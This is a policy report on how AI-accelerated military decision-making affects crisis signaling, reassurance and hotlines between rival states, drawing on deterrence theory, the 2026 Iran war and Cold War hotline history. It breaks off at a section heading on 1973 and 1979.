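# Signaling and reassurance between rivals when AI speeds up military decisions

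## How rivals communicate in a crisis, and why it takes time

In a crisis, armed states are somewhere between peace and war. Each government threatens, readies its forces and negotiates, often on the same day. Neither can see what the other intends, so each infers this from the other's words and actions, including speeches, diplomatic notes, ship movements and missile readiness, and tries to influence what the other infers about it. Sending, understanding and answering these messages takes time. Artificial intelligence now helps militaries detect threats, choose responses and strike targets faster, and it is unclear whether rivals will still have enough time to understand each other.

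### Basic terms

Two imaginary states, A and B, can illustrate most of the definitions. They face each other across a strait, and both claim an island in it.

A *signal* is a statement or act by which a state tries to tell a rival what it intends or is willing to do. For example, A's president might declare that A will fight if B lands troops on the island. The aim of that signal is *deterrence*, keeping a rival from acting by convincing it that acting would leave it worse off. It works if B calls off a landing because it expects A to sink the transports. *Reassurance* means convincing a rival that one does not intend to attack or exploit it. A might reassure B by announcing that a naval exercise will stay on A's side of the strait and then keeping its ships there. Deterrence depends on some reassurance, because if B expects A to attack whatever B does, A's threat gives B no reason to hold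 back.

The *decision cycle* is the repeated sequence of detecting, interpreting, deciding and acting. For example, B's radar picks up A's ships, analysts judge where they are heading, a commander decides to shadow them, a frigate sails, and the radar crew looks again. The best-known version of the cycle is the observe-orient-decide-act loop of the American colonel John Boyd. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military uses of AI, uses Boyd's loop to show what decision-support systems do. These programs analyze data and recommend targets or courses of action to the people who decide. In the "decide" phase, they generate and rank options. Militaries have had such systems since the 1970s.

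*Crisis stability* is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. A and B would have it if each kept enough missiles on submarines that a surprise attack could not destroy. The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in 1960 that fear of a first strike can itself push a state to strike first. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, prefers a narrower definition, limited to nuclear weapons, in which a crisis is stable if neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use them first out of fear that the other is about to. Under this definition, signals can affect stability by changing what each side believes. Acton notes that Cold War modelers concentrated on silo hardness and missile accuracy because they could easily put numbers on these, and they had no such numbers for misperception or poor communication.

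Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. States do not always escalate on purpose. *Inadvertent escalation* follows from a deliberate act that affects the rival in a way nobody expected. In 1950, for example, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea and brought China into the war, which their leaders had thought would not happen. *Accidental escalation* follows from an act that nobody in authority intended. In August 1940, German bombers hit London by mistake, and Britain sent its first raid against Berlin the next night. A timely explanation might help in either case. But few conflicts in history have broken out without policymakers' authorization, according to *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), an essay from the MIT Center for International Studies. The more usual danger is that leaders deliberately take a military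 step because they have misread the other side.

### Why rivals doubt each other's words

A government may not get an honest answer by asking a rival what it intends, even if misreading that rival could lead to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why German leaders in 1914 did not ask Britain and Russia what they would do if Austria attacked Serbia. War hurts both sides, so both should want to share what they know and settle. But each also wants a good settlement, which gives it a motive to exaggerate its strength or its willingness to fight.

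Suppose A is deciding how much of the disputed waters to seize, and plans to take less if B sounds determined and more if B sounds mild. B then does best to sound determined whether or not it would fight. A knows this, so B's words carry no information, and A seizes as much as it would have if B had said nothing. Fearon proved this result for announcements that require no sacrifice to make, and found that under those conditions talking does not change the risk of war. He allows for exceptions, such as states that meet in similar disputes often enough to care about their reputation for honesty. In July 1914 Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, but the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

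Peaceful statements are also unreliable, because a state planning an attack has good reason to sound harmless until it is ready. In Fearon's account of 1914, the German chancellor pretended to go along with British proposals for mediation, partly because revealing how far he backed Austria would have made Germany look like the aggressor.

### The security dilemma

Actions are harder to fake than words, but a rival can misread them. Political scientists use the term *security dilemma* for the problem that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasted this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. States have few such options. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also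 raid coasts and cut off colonies. In the strait, A might place air-defense missiles on its shore to protect its airfields, and B's planners would notice that the same missiles could cover A's bombers as they returned from a raid.

A government that disperses its mobile missiles during a nuclear alert makes them harder to destroy, which should ease its own fears. But Acton observes that dispersal can also send an unintended escalatory signal and raise the odds of an accidental or unauthorized launch. Milder steps can also be misread. In *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, Dennis Phua writes that an opponent may mistake extra surveillance for target selection, and consultations among allies for the formation of a coalition against it.

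The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on time. Jervis traces much of it to how much a state would suffer if it cooperated and its rival did not. A state that would suffer little has "a margin of time and error", so it can wait to see what the rival does and need not respond to the first ambiguous sign of menace. If the harm would be great, the state has to choose before it knows what the rival will do. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain, an island, could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, but Austria had strong powers on its borders and would by then have been in grave danger. By the same reasoning, a weapon or planning system that lets a surprise attack do more damage sooner puts both rivals in a position more like Austria's.

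As Fearon argues, the security dilemma does not explain war by itself. If an insecure state arms and a frightened neighbor responds with an attack that the first state neither expected nor wanted, the first state miscalculated. That leaves the question of why signaling and bargaining did not prevent the mistake. Fearon's explanation is that rivals have reasons to mislead each other. Delay could also explain it, since a signal that would have prevented the attack may not have arrived in time.

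### The life of a signal

Leaders who want to calm a rival first have to decide whether to telephone, make a public statement or pull something back, and whether any of these would look weak. Experienced people disagree about these choices. In 2023 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran a crisis game with national security professionals. The players readily agreed on diplomacy but then split over whether to call publicly for de-escalation or to warn the rival's elites in private, according to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*.

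Suppose A decides to turn back two warships as a signal to B. The order has to go down the chain of command, and then it takes time before an observer can tell that the ships have changed course. B has to detect the turn before it can be reassured.

Next, B has to interpret the move. The ships may have given up, gone to refuel, or made room for a missile strike, and a single movement usually has several plausible explanations. When China held large exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, as RSIS recounts, other governments could plausibly read them as political messaging, coercion or preparation for conflict, and had to consider their responses without being able to rule any of these out. B's leaders then debate what to do, probably while consulting allies and generals who dislike losing readiness. If they decide to stand down, new orders have to reach every unit involved, including any that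 are hard to contact.

Crisis communication between rivals takes time mostly because of people and institutions, and sending the messages adds little. On warning, RSIS argues that software can flag an anomaly and produce response options in seconds, but that weighing intentions, consulting allies and judging how others will see a step are much harder to speed up. An article from United Nations University describes diplomacy, law and democratic oversight as slow by design, so that officials can weigh consequences and build legitimacy. The reasoning in both pieces is sound, but neither measures how long the stages take.

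Software that speeds up detection can also make signals harder to interpret. Players in the CSIS game wanted more surveillance in the region, but worried that the rival's AI-assisted warning systems might not distinguish a show of resolve from deliberate escalation. They expected direct talks to reduce that risk. According to the report, wars are rare, so a program trained on past deployments would more likely treat extra surveillance as routine than as preparation for war. That would make false alarms less likely, but it could also cause the rival to miss a signal that a government wants it to notice.

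### Message time and action time

Two durations help compare the speed of crisis communication with the pace of military events. *Message time* runs from one side's decision to send a signal until the other side makes a decision that takes the signal into account. *Action time* runs from the same starting point until the next irreversible military step. A signal can change the rival's next step only if message time is shorter than action time. This report uses these terms for convenience, and they do not come from a published model.

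In a hypothetical case, A's leaders decide at noon to turn their ships around. The order and the turn take 40 minutes, B's radar crews need 20 minutes to confirm the new course, its analysts spend an hour interpreting it, and its cabinet debates for two hours, so message time is four hours. B's forces have approval to strike A's port as soon as they are ready, which will be at 6 p.m., so action time is six hours. The cabinet therefore has two hours left to call off the strike.

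If B has software that halves the remaining preparation time and detects the ships' turn immediately, the strike will launch at three o'clock. The message time also falls, but only to three hours and forty minutes, so the missiles launch while the cabinet is still debating. Even if A could send its signal instantly, interpreting and debating it would take until three.

Some steps take a state much longer than others. Acton sorts the reactions of a state that fears nuclear attack by how long they take. Using nuclear weapons takes anywhere from seconds to days, raising the alert level of nuclear forces takes hours or days, redeploying existing weapons takes months or years, and building new ones takes years. A signal that takes six hours may therefore come in time to stop an alert but too late to stop a launch. A late signal may still influence a later step, but by then the rival has more to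 undo. In Fearon's account of 1914, the British foreign secretary may not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until 29 July, when diplomatic and military moves had already made it harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

Much of the worry about AI is that the time it takes to act will fall faster than the time it takes to exchange messages. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that shorter decision times may undermine de-escalation by hotline. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) argues that relying too heavily on AI in military decisions risks unintended engagements and leaves less room for timely diplomacy. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), the strategist James Johnson argued in 2023 that compressed timelines and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signaling that nuclear stability depends on.

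These are predictions, and AI could also shorten the time messages take. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that escalation will outpace diplomatic response as AI systems spread, but says AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it, by improving early warning and communication. CSIS likewise objects that writers on inadvertent escalation often discount the calming effect of better information. Whether AI speeds up escalation or communication more will depend on which stages of each it shortens.

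### Four tools, two questions

Governments have four main tools for communicating under this pressure. A *hotline* is a standing, dedicated link between governments or militaries for use in a crisis, and it shortens message time by reducing delays in sending. A *deliberate pause* lengthens action time by delaying military action to allow for thought, verification or an answer. A *costly signal* is one that a state without the claimed intention would find too expensive or risky to send, such as a troop mobilization by a government that says it will fight. *Visible restraint* means not taking an available military step, in a way the rival can observe, as when A leaves its bombers parked in the open.

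A signal has to reach the rival in time and be believed, and a tool that helps with one may do nothing for the other. A's president can reach B's by telephone within minutes and still fail to convince them, for the reasons Fearon gives. Sending an armored division back to barracks is more convincing, but it may take days, and B has to observe it by satellite.

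## Which military decisions AI speeds up, and by how much

AI shortens some parts of the decision cycle far more than others. The best public evidence comes from the United States, which used AI on a large scale in its 2026 war on Iran and whose commanders have talked openly about the results. Most of this evidence concerns the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir that gathers intelligence from many sources, shows it on a digital map and helps staff pick targets. By March 2026 every American regional command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

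### From sensing to striking

The cycle starts with sensing. Software now scans satellite pictures and drone video for vehicles, launchers and buildings. In Iraq and Afghanistan, analysts did this by watching large amounts of footage, as the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley (2026), told a House committee in May. The clearest public figures for this stage measure accuracy rather than speed. According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and reported by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has probably improved since then, but somebody still has to catch its wrong identifications, which uses up part of the time saved.

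Next, staff combine reports from different sensors and agencies and pass the result to whoever needs it. The most exact measurement of time saved comes from this stage. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that people would have needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top-secret intelligence about threats into a cockpit. In the Iran war, nine of his crew members used AI "bots" to convert the data to a lower classification and deliver it in two to three seconds, at least 400 times faster, according to Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026). This use was defensive because it warned crews about Iranian threats.

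Officials make their largest claims about nominating targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Stanley testified that Maven had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds." Semafor's article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes a more modest claim about the same software, that it condensed hours or days of work into minutes. The two figures may cover different steps, because a program can produce a list of targets almost at once but a person needs minutes to check each one. In an Army demonstration some years ago, 20 people with Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. This hundredfold reduction in staff does not mean that each target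 took a hundredth of the time.

The best figures on how much AI speeds up proposing plans come from an Air Force experiment in Las Vegas. Henley (2025), in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, reports that machines produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams of people alone. MilitarySpot's *Air Force Using AI in Complex Battlespaces* reports that two companies each supplied more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need five hours to read those for a single problem, so in practice the software also has to do much of the choosing.

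Officials say they have kept authorization for people. Defense One (2026) lists the steps American staffs follow. Intelligence officers build a database of possible targets and a no-strike list of places such as schools, a specialist matches targets to weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and other staff write the war plan and the orders. Maven shortens some of these steps, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Adm. Brad Cooper, who runs the war as head of US Central Command, has also promised that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Speeding up the earlier stages still affects authorization, because it gives the same people more targets to approve.

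Software saves little time in the final stage if the weapon has far to fly. A Tomahawk cruise missile travels at roughly 550 miles an hour, so it needs almost an hour to reach a target 500 miles away, however quickly staff chose the target. Autonomous weapons can save the time an operator would spend on the final approach, but they have trouble finding targets. One interviewee in the Air Force Times report on Ukrainian drones said that automatic targeting found fewer than half of the targets because troops camouflage them.

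Nearly all of these figures come from commanders, officials or companies with an interest in the systems, and these sources seldom explain when the timing began and ended. The figures are good evidence that AI saves a lot of staff time, but weak evidence of exactly how much.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The war began on 28 February 2026. The joint American and Israeli attack hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours with Maven's help and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. American forces went on to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Pentagon users were meanwhile using 20 billion tokens (the fragments of text that language models process) a day. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* describes how Maven combined intelligence and ranked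 targets, Anthropic's language model Claude added a layer of reasoning inside Maven, and Lattice, from the company Anduril, merged data from sensors.

The opening rate of a thousand targets a day, or one every 86 seconds, is a better measure of how much the organization could process than of how long a single decision took. Twenty teams working in parallel could have kept that pace while spending almost half an hour on each target. Intelligence staff can also prepare targets long before a war. Over the whole 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day, a third of the opening rate.

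The speed did not end the war. In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets, but in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers using the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." He also warned that operators have very little time to check that a proposed target is legitimate.

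That warning applies to the worst known error of the war, when American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab on the first day. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while Turse's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175 dead. The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November, so public accounts of it come mainly from officials who spoke to reporters. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), the investigators found that outdated intelligence, old satellite imagery and reliance on AI-assisted targeting all contributed to the strike.

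*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from an openly partisan newsletter, summarizes a detailed account that Bloomberg published in September. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. By 2017 a wall separated it from the compound. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't linked to the main intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on Los Angeles Times reporting, also identifies the missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures. The Pentagon had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

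People disagree about AI's share of the blame. According to Erfan's summary, staff used Maven to do in minutes the vetting that used to take hours, and some expected it to flag the outdated file, but it did not. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir later gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. Semafor's sources also blamed people, pointing out that reviewers with old information had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless someone compared new satellite pictures with old ones.

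None of these accounts establishes that Maven picked out the school by itself. The bad record was years old, and a slower staff might also have missed it. But the comparison takes time, and the pace of the first day left little. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that unchallenged false assumptions often cause such deaths, and that AI that simply copies existing military tasks can speed up such errors.

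### Who makes the fast decision

Maven speeds up decisions that people still make. An officer approves the strike, but has less time for each target or more targets to review. A rival's signal can still prevent a strike, because an officer or minister who learns that the rival has turned its ships around can hold fire.

Militaries can also delegate a decision to a machine in advance. For decades, some warships have carried guns that can fire on incoming missiles automatically, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. The Soviet Union built a similar nuclear system called Perimeter. By most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders (Horowitz, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*). A rival's signal can affect a delegated decision only if it reaches somebody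 who can switch the system off, or if the designers allowed for it, for example with a rule to ignore aircraft that turn back before a certain line.

If both rivals delegate decisions to machines, the machines may start reacting to each other. Suppose B's air defenses lock their radar onto any drone within 20 kilometers of the coast and fire at anything that jams the radar. A's patrol drones jam any radar that locks onto them, and A's ships fire at any battery that shoots at a drone. Each rule looks defensive to the people who wrote it. But if a drone drifts to 19 kilometers, B's radar locks on, the drone jams it, B's battery fires and A's ships fire back. The whole exchange could take a minute or two, without anyone in either capital deciding on any of these steps.

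### The flash war argument

Writers on autonomous weapons call this danger a *flash war*, after the stock market crash of 2010, in which trading programs reacted to one another within minutes. They argue that each system's output becomes the other's input, so two sets of rules that are harmless separately can produce a series of escalating responses when they interact.

The exchange grows only if each side answers with more than it received. If each response is *k* times as strong as the move before it, the *n*th response is *k*ⁿ times as strong as the first move. With *k* = 1.2, the exchange grows tenfold in 13 responses. Officials have almost two weeks to notice and change the rules if there is one response a day, but only about a minute if there is one every five seconds. With *k* = 0.8, the exchange dies away, and faster responses make it die away sooner. Speed therefore determines whether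 people have time to step in when a clash is growing, but not whether it grows.

A harmless version of the loop ran on Amazon in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price slightly below the first's, so each round raised both prices by about a quarter. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, yet the price passed $23 million before anyone stepped in, which shows that people can fail to stop even a slow loop if nobody is watching it.

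No war is known to have begun this way, and warfare differs from trading in ways that weaken the analogy. Drones and missiles must travel to their targets, which limits the speed of each exchange of attacks. Jamming and cyberattacks arrive almost instantly, so the argument is stronger for them. The argument also requires both rivals to have let AI decide when to fire. Horowitz doubts that leaders would readily do this where nuclear escalation is possible, because they want to avoid limiting their own choices.

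### What stays slow

A government still has to debate what to do and consult its allies, and after an unexplained attack it has to find out who was responsible. These steps have often taken weeks. On 26 March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship Cheonan, and an international team took until 20 May to announce that a North Korean torpedo had caused it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, NATO's members agreed within about a day that their mutual defense clause would apply if the attack had come from abroad. They did not confirm that it had until 2 October, after American officials briefed them on the evidence.

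AI could shorten some of this work, such as searching intercepted messages. But the delay can also come after a government has the evidence, as it did with the Minab strike. By Erfan's account, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, while President Trump suggested publicly that Iran was to blame. More than a week after the strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would say only that the investigation was continuing. On 11 March the press reported a preliminary finding of a "targeting error", and almost nine months after the strike the full findings were still secret. Iran and the United States were already at war, but in a crisis short of war, the other side would have spent those days wondering whether the attack had been deliberate.

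The slow stages also delay signals more than they delay strikes. Once leaders have approved a campaign, staff can choose and hit thousands of targets without going back to the cabinet, but leaders must debate each new offer from the rival. Suppose A's forces take six hours to prepare each wave of strikes, and A's cabinet needs four hours to consider a ceasefire offer from B. An offer that arrives just after one wave can still stop the next. If software cuts the preparation to 30 minutes but the cabinet still needs about four hours, A can launch seven more waves before the cabinet decides.

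By the same reasoning, AI probably speeds up the initial decision to go to war less, since leaders debate that at their own pace. The exception is a government that expects a devastating first strike and thinks it cannot wait.

### July 1914 and the missile age

Europe's governments faced a similar gap in July 1914. Telegrams travelled between capitals within hours, while general staffs had planned mobilization around railway timetables. Austria declared war on Serbia by telegram on 28 July. The next day Tsar Nicholas II approved a general mobilization of the Russian army, then cancelled it that evening because of a telegram from his cousin, the German emperor Wilhelm II. But Russian generals and ministers argued that mobilizing only part of the army would disrupt any later general mobilization, and on 30 July the tsar gave the order again. Germany's war plan depended on defeating France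 before Russia was ready, so on 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilizing, and on 1 August it declared war.

That same day, Wilhelm briefly believed that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he asked his army chief, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east. Moltke replied that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men. After the war, a general who had run the army's railway section wrote a book to show that his trains could have moved much of the army east. The year before the crisis, Moltke's staff had stopped updating its separate plan for a war in the east, so the rigidity came partly from their own choices. Planning software might have helped, because a staff that can draw up a new plan in minutes has less reason to tell its leader that the old one cannot be stopped.

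Ballistic missiles later cut the time from days to minutes. A missile launched from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely showed an incoming American attack. As Horowitz recounts, the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning to be false and reported a malfunction. Time pressure can also cause deadly errors when there is no nuclear alarm. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Investigators attributed the error to overwhelmed personnel. Nuclear states have lived with short warning partly by keeping missiles on submarines, which lets them wait to see whether an alarm is real.

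Short warning times and slow diplomacy both predate AI. AI puts ordinary military operations, which go on every day of a crisis, under time pressure closer to that of a nuclear alert. It also makes it easier for two automated systems to face each other with nobody in Petrov's position.

### Does speed make war more likely?

Horowitz sets out both sides of this debate. In the pessimistic case, a state may fear losing a fast conventional war before its leaders can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land, or authorize commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Time pressure also makes people rely more on quick intuition, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, than on slower deliberate thought.

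Horowitz argues that the risks of AI may make states more cautious about using it. Militaries test their weapons because they want them to work and to stay under their control. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear use. Horowitz expects the most caution from states that are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting. He says the evidence is too thin to settle the question.

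The Minab strike is some evidence against the idea that militaries will be careful. The Pentagon had cut the staff who check for civilian harm and then relied on software during a very fast campaign. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and a targeting error there did not endanger the United States itself. Horowitz's argument is more convincing where a mistake could destroy the country that makes it.

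Even a cautious state may trust its software too much at first. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse, because they missed events it failed to point out and followed its advice even when their training and other reliable information contradicted it. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to notice the outdated file on the school may have made a similar mistake. Horowitz expects such overconfidence to be worst while a technology is new. Users may then trust it too little for a time, before experience corrects their expectations.

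Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, have found that single technologies rarely cause deterrence to fail. This fits the crisis of 1914, which railways shaped, although they did not create the quarrel between Austria and Serbia. The finding is a good reason to doubt that faster targeting alone would start a war between rivals who see no other reason to fight. It is less reassuring once a crisis has begun, when events may move too fast for anyone to stop them.

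Sceptics also argue that AI can give leaders time. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need ten to confirm the launch, software that confirms it in one minute gives leaders nine more minutes to decide. Horowitz suggests that this could let them think more slowly and reduce the pressure to launch on a false alarm. But the software would have to be trustworthy, and developers have to train it on simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones. Leaders would also have to use the extra minutes to think rather than to strike sooner. Cooper praised the use of AI in Iran for helping commanders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react." Using AI this way also leaves the enemy less time to back down.

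## Hotlines: how long a message takes and whether anyone answers

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war, and their leaders had no quick way to write to each other. On 26 October, at 4:43 p.m. in Moscow (9:43 a.m. in Washington), a messenger brought the American embassy a letter in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, looked for a way out of the Cuban missile crisis. The embassy sent its translation in a *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), dated 7 p.m. Moscow time, more than two hours later. The first part reached Washington at about 6 p.m. local time and the last at about 9 p.m., so the full text took about eleven hours to reach President John F. Kennedy.

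The Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams through Western Union, a commercial company whose messenger came to collect them. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that his staff "could only pray" that the messenger would not stop on the way to chat with a girl (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

Both leaders got around the delay by going public. On 28 October Khrushchev had his decision to withdraw the missiles read out on the radio. In the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), Kennedy said he was answering the broadcast at once, although the official text had not reached him. The White House gave his answer to the press at 4:35 p.m., 28 minutes before the time on the cable. Because everyone could listen, radio didn't work for concessions that a leader wanted to keep quiet. Kennedy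 sent his promise to remove American missiles from Turkey privately, through Dobrynin.

### A written link

In 1958, the economist Thomas Schelling and a magazine editor, Jess Gorkin, suggested to American officials that they set up a direct line with Moscow. Talks stalled until the Cuban missile crisis gave the American and Soviet governments a reason to hurry. The United States proposed a link in December 1962, the two governments signed an agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened on 30 August, according to *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020).

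The 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow used teletype machines, which print typed messages at the other end, rather than a red telephone. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)* describes a cable joining the machines through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup. The backup was needed because the cable could be cut, and Crypto Museum reports that a Finnish farmer once cut it with a bulldozer.

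Planners first considered a telephone. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, explain that officials feared a leader on the phone might lose his temper, phrase something badly or agree to something in haste, and that an interpreter might make mistakes. Text gave each side time to read and think. The designers accepted somewhat slower messages in return for fewer misunderstandings.

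The two governments agreed to use satellite circuits for the hotline in 1971 and had them working by 1978. They added fax machines by 1986 and moved to email in January 2008. Each upgrade made the line faster or more reliable, but its best-documented use, in 1967, suggests that transmission was never the main cause of delay.

### Five minutes and eight hours in 1967

In June 1967 Israel fought Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, the United States supported Israel, and each superpower worried that the other might join in. Neither had used the hotline in the three weeks of rising tension before the war. On 5 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to send a message to President Lyndon Johnson (*Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*). According to Electrospaces (2012), Defense Secretary Robert McNamara then discovered that the line ended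 in the Pentagon and ordered a quick connection to the White House. Johnson's reply reached Moscow at 8:59 a.m. Washington time, 72 minutes after the time on Kosygin's message (*Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, 1967).

Johnson's hotline message began "Comrade Kosygin" because American operators had asked their Moscow counterparts how to address the premier and copied the reply. The greeting startled Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, and the Soviets wondered whether Johnson was making fun of them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, recounted this in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an interview about the exchanges.

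The next day's delay was more serious. At 10:02 a.m. on 6 June, Johnson urged Kosygin to support a UN resolution for a ceasefire and a withdrawal behind the armistice lines. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. Meanwhile, the Soviet ambassador to the UN, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a ceasefire without any withdrawal, which Kosygin then regretted. Thompson thought the United States would probably have agreed to the version with withdrawal, so without the muddle the Soviet Union's allies might have got a better resolution.

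The hotline itself had worked. Simon and Simon trace the trouble to slow communication between Moscow and its mission in New York, and to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee. The Politburo had apparently settled the contents of the message Kosygin sent earlier that day at a meeting that ended at 3 a.m., about ten hours before the message went out. A deputy foreign minister finally telephoned New York on an open line, against security rules, to say that new instructions were coming. A fast link between two leaders is of limited use if their diplomats get instructions much later.

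On 10 June 1967, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin warned over the hotline that unless the troops stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions, including military." Logs in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, record when each message moved from desk to desk. The table converts those times into elapsed minutes for the three messages Kosygin sent that morning.

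| Stage | 8:48 message | 9:44 message | 11:31 message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission from Moscow | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Rough translation | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Delivery to Johnson | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Johnson and his advisers settle a reply | 25 | 45 | 11 |
| Preparing and sending the reply | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 51 | 74 | 27 |

Transmission from Moscow took 15 of the 152 minutes, while Johnson and his advisers spent 81 minutes deciding what to say. They argued over whether a polite answer would look like backing down, and Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, tried to learn through friendly embassies in Damascus whether the Israelis really were pressing on. Kosygin's 9:44 message, which disputed what Johnson had just told him about Syria, left Moscow only five minutes after Johnson's reply was on the line. Four days earlier, Kosygin had needed more than eight hours to reply. The equipment was the same,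 but this time the Soviet leaders were evidently ready to answer.

### Did the messages change anything?

The clearest success came on 8 June, after Israeli forces attacked the USS Liberty, an American intelligence ship. American aircraft flew toward the ship, and Soviet observers could have mistaken them for an attack on Egypt. Johnson used the hotline to explain where the planes were going and why. Kosygin passed the explanation on to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Thompson said the message made a big impression on the Soviets.

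Johnson also used the line to complain that Soviet newspapers were accusing American pilots of fighting for Israel. He wrote that Kosygin should check, since "you know where our carriers are." The Soviet navy asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which confirmed that the Americans were telling the truth, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet press. American diplomats had made the same complaint through ordinary channels with little effect. Fearon's argument that rivals discount each other's words applies less to a claim like this one, which the Soviets could check with their own ships.

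The hotline exchange over the threat of 10 June is harder to count as a success. Miller judges that the hotline intensified the crisis at this point. Johnson answered calmly in writing but also moved the Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. The danger passed partly because Israel had captured the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Johnson's advisers learned from a televised meeting of the UN Security Council that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. Simon and Simon credit American restraint for the outcome and conclude that Johnson was only partly right to say the hotline had eased tension.

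They also point to a drawback of fast messages. That day a Soviet intelligence officer had lunch with an American official to find out how Washington would react if Soviet forces intervened, but the leaders had finished their exchange by the time he could report. Their later article, *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington Hotline*, is more favorable, arguing that the line helps crisis stability by giving leaders a setting in which they can trust each other temporarily. The Liberty exchange fits that argument well, though Kosygin's ultimatum two days later does not.

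### Quick answers in 1973 and 1979

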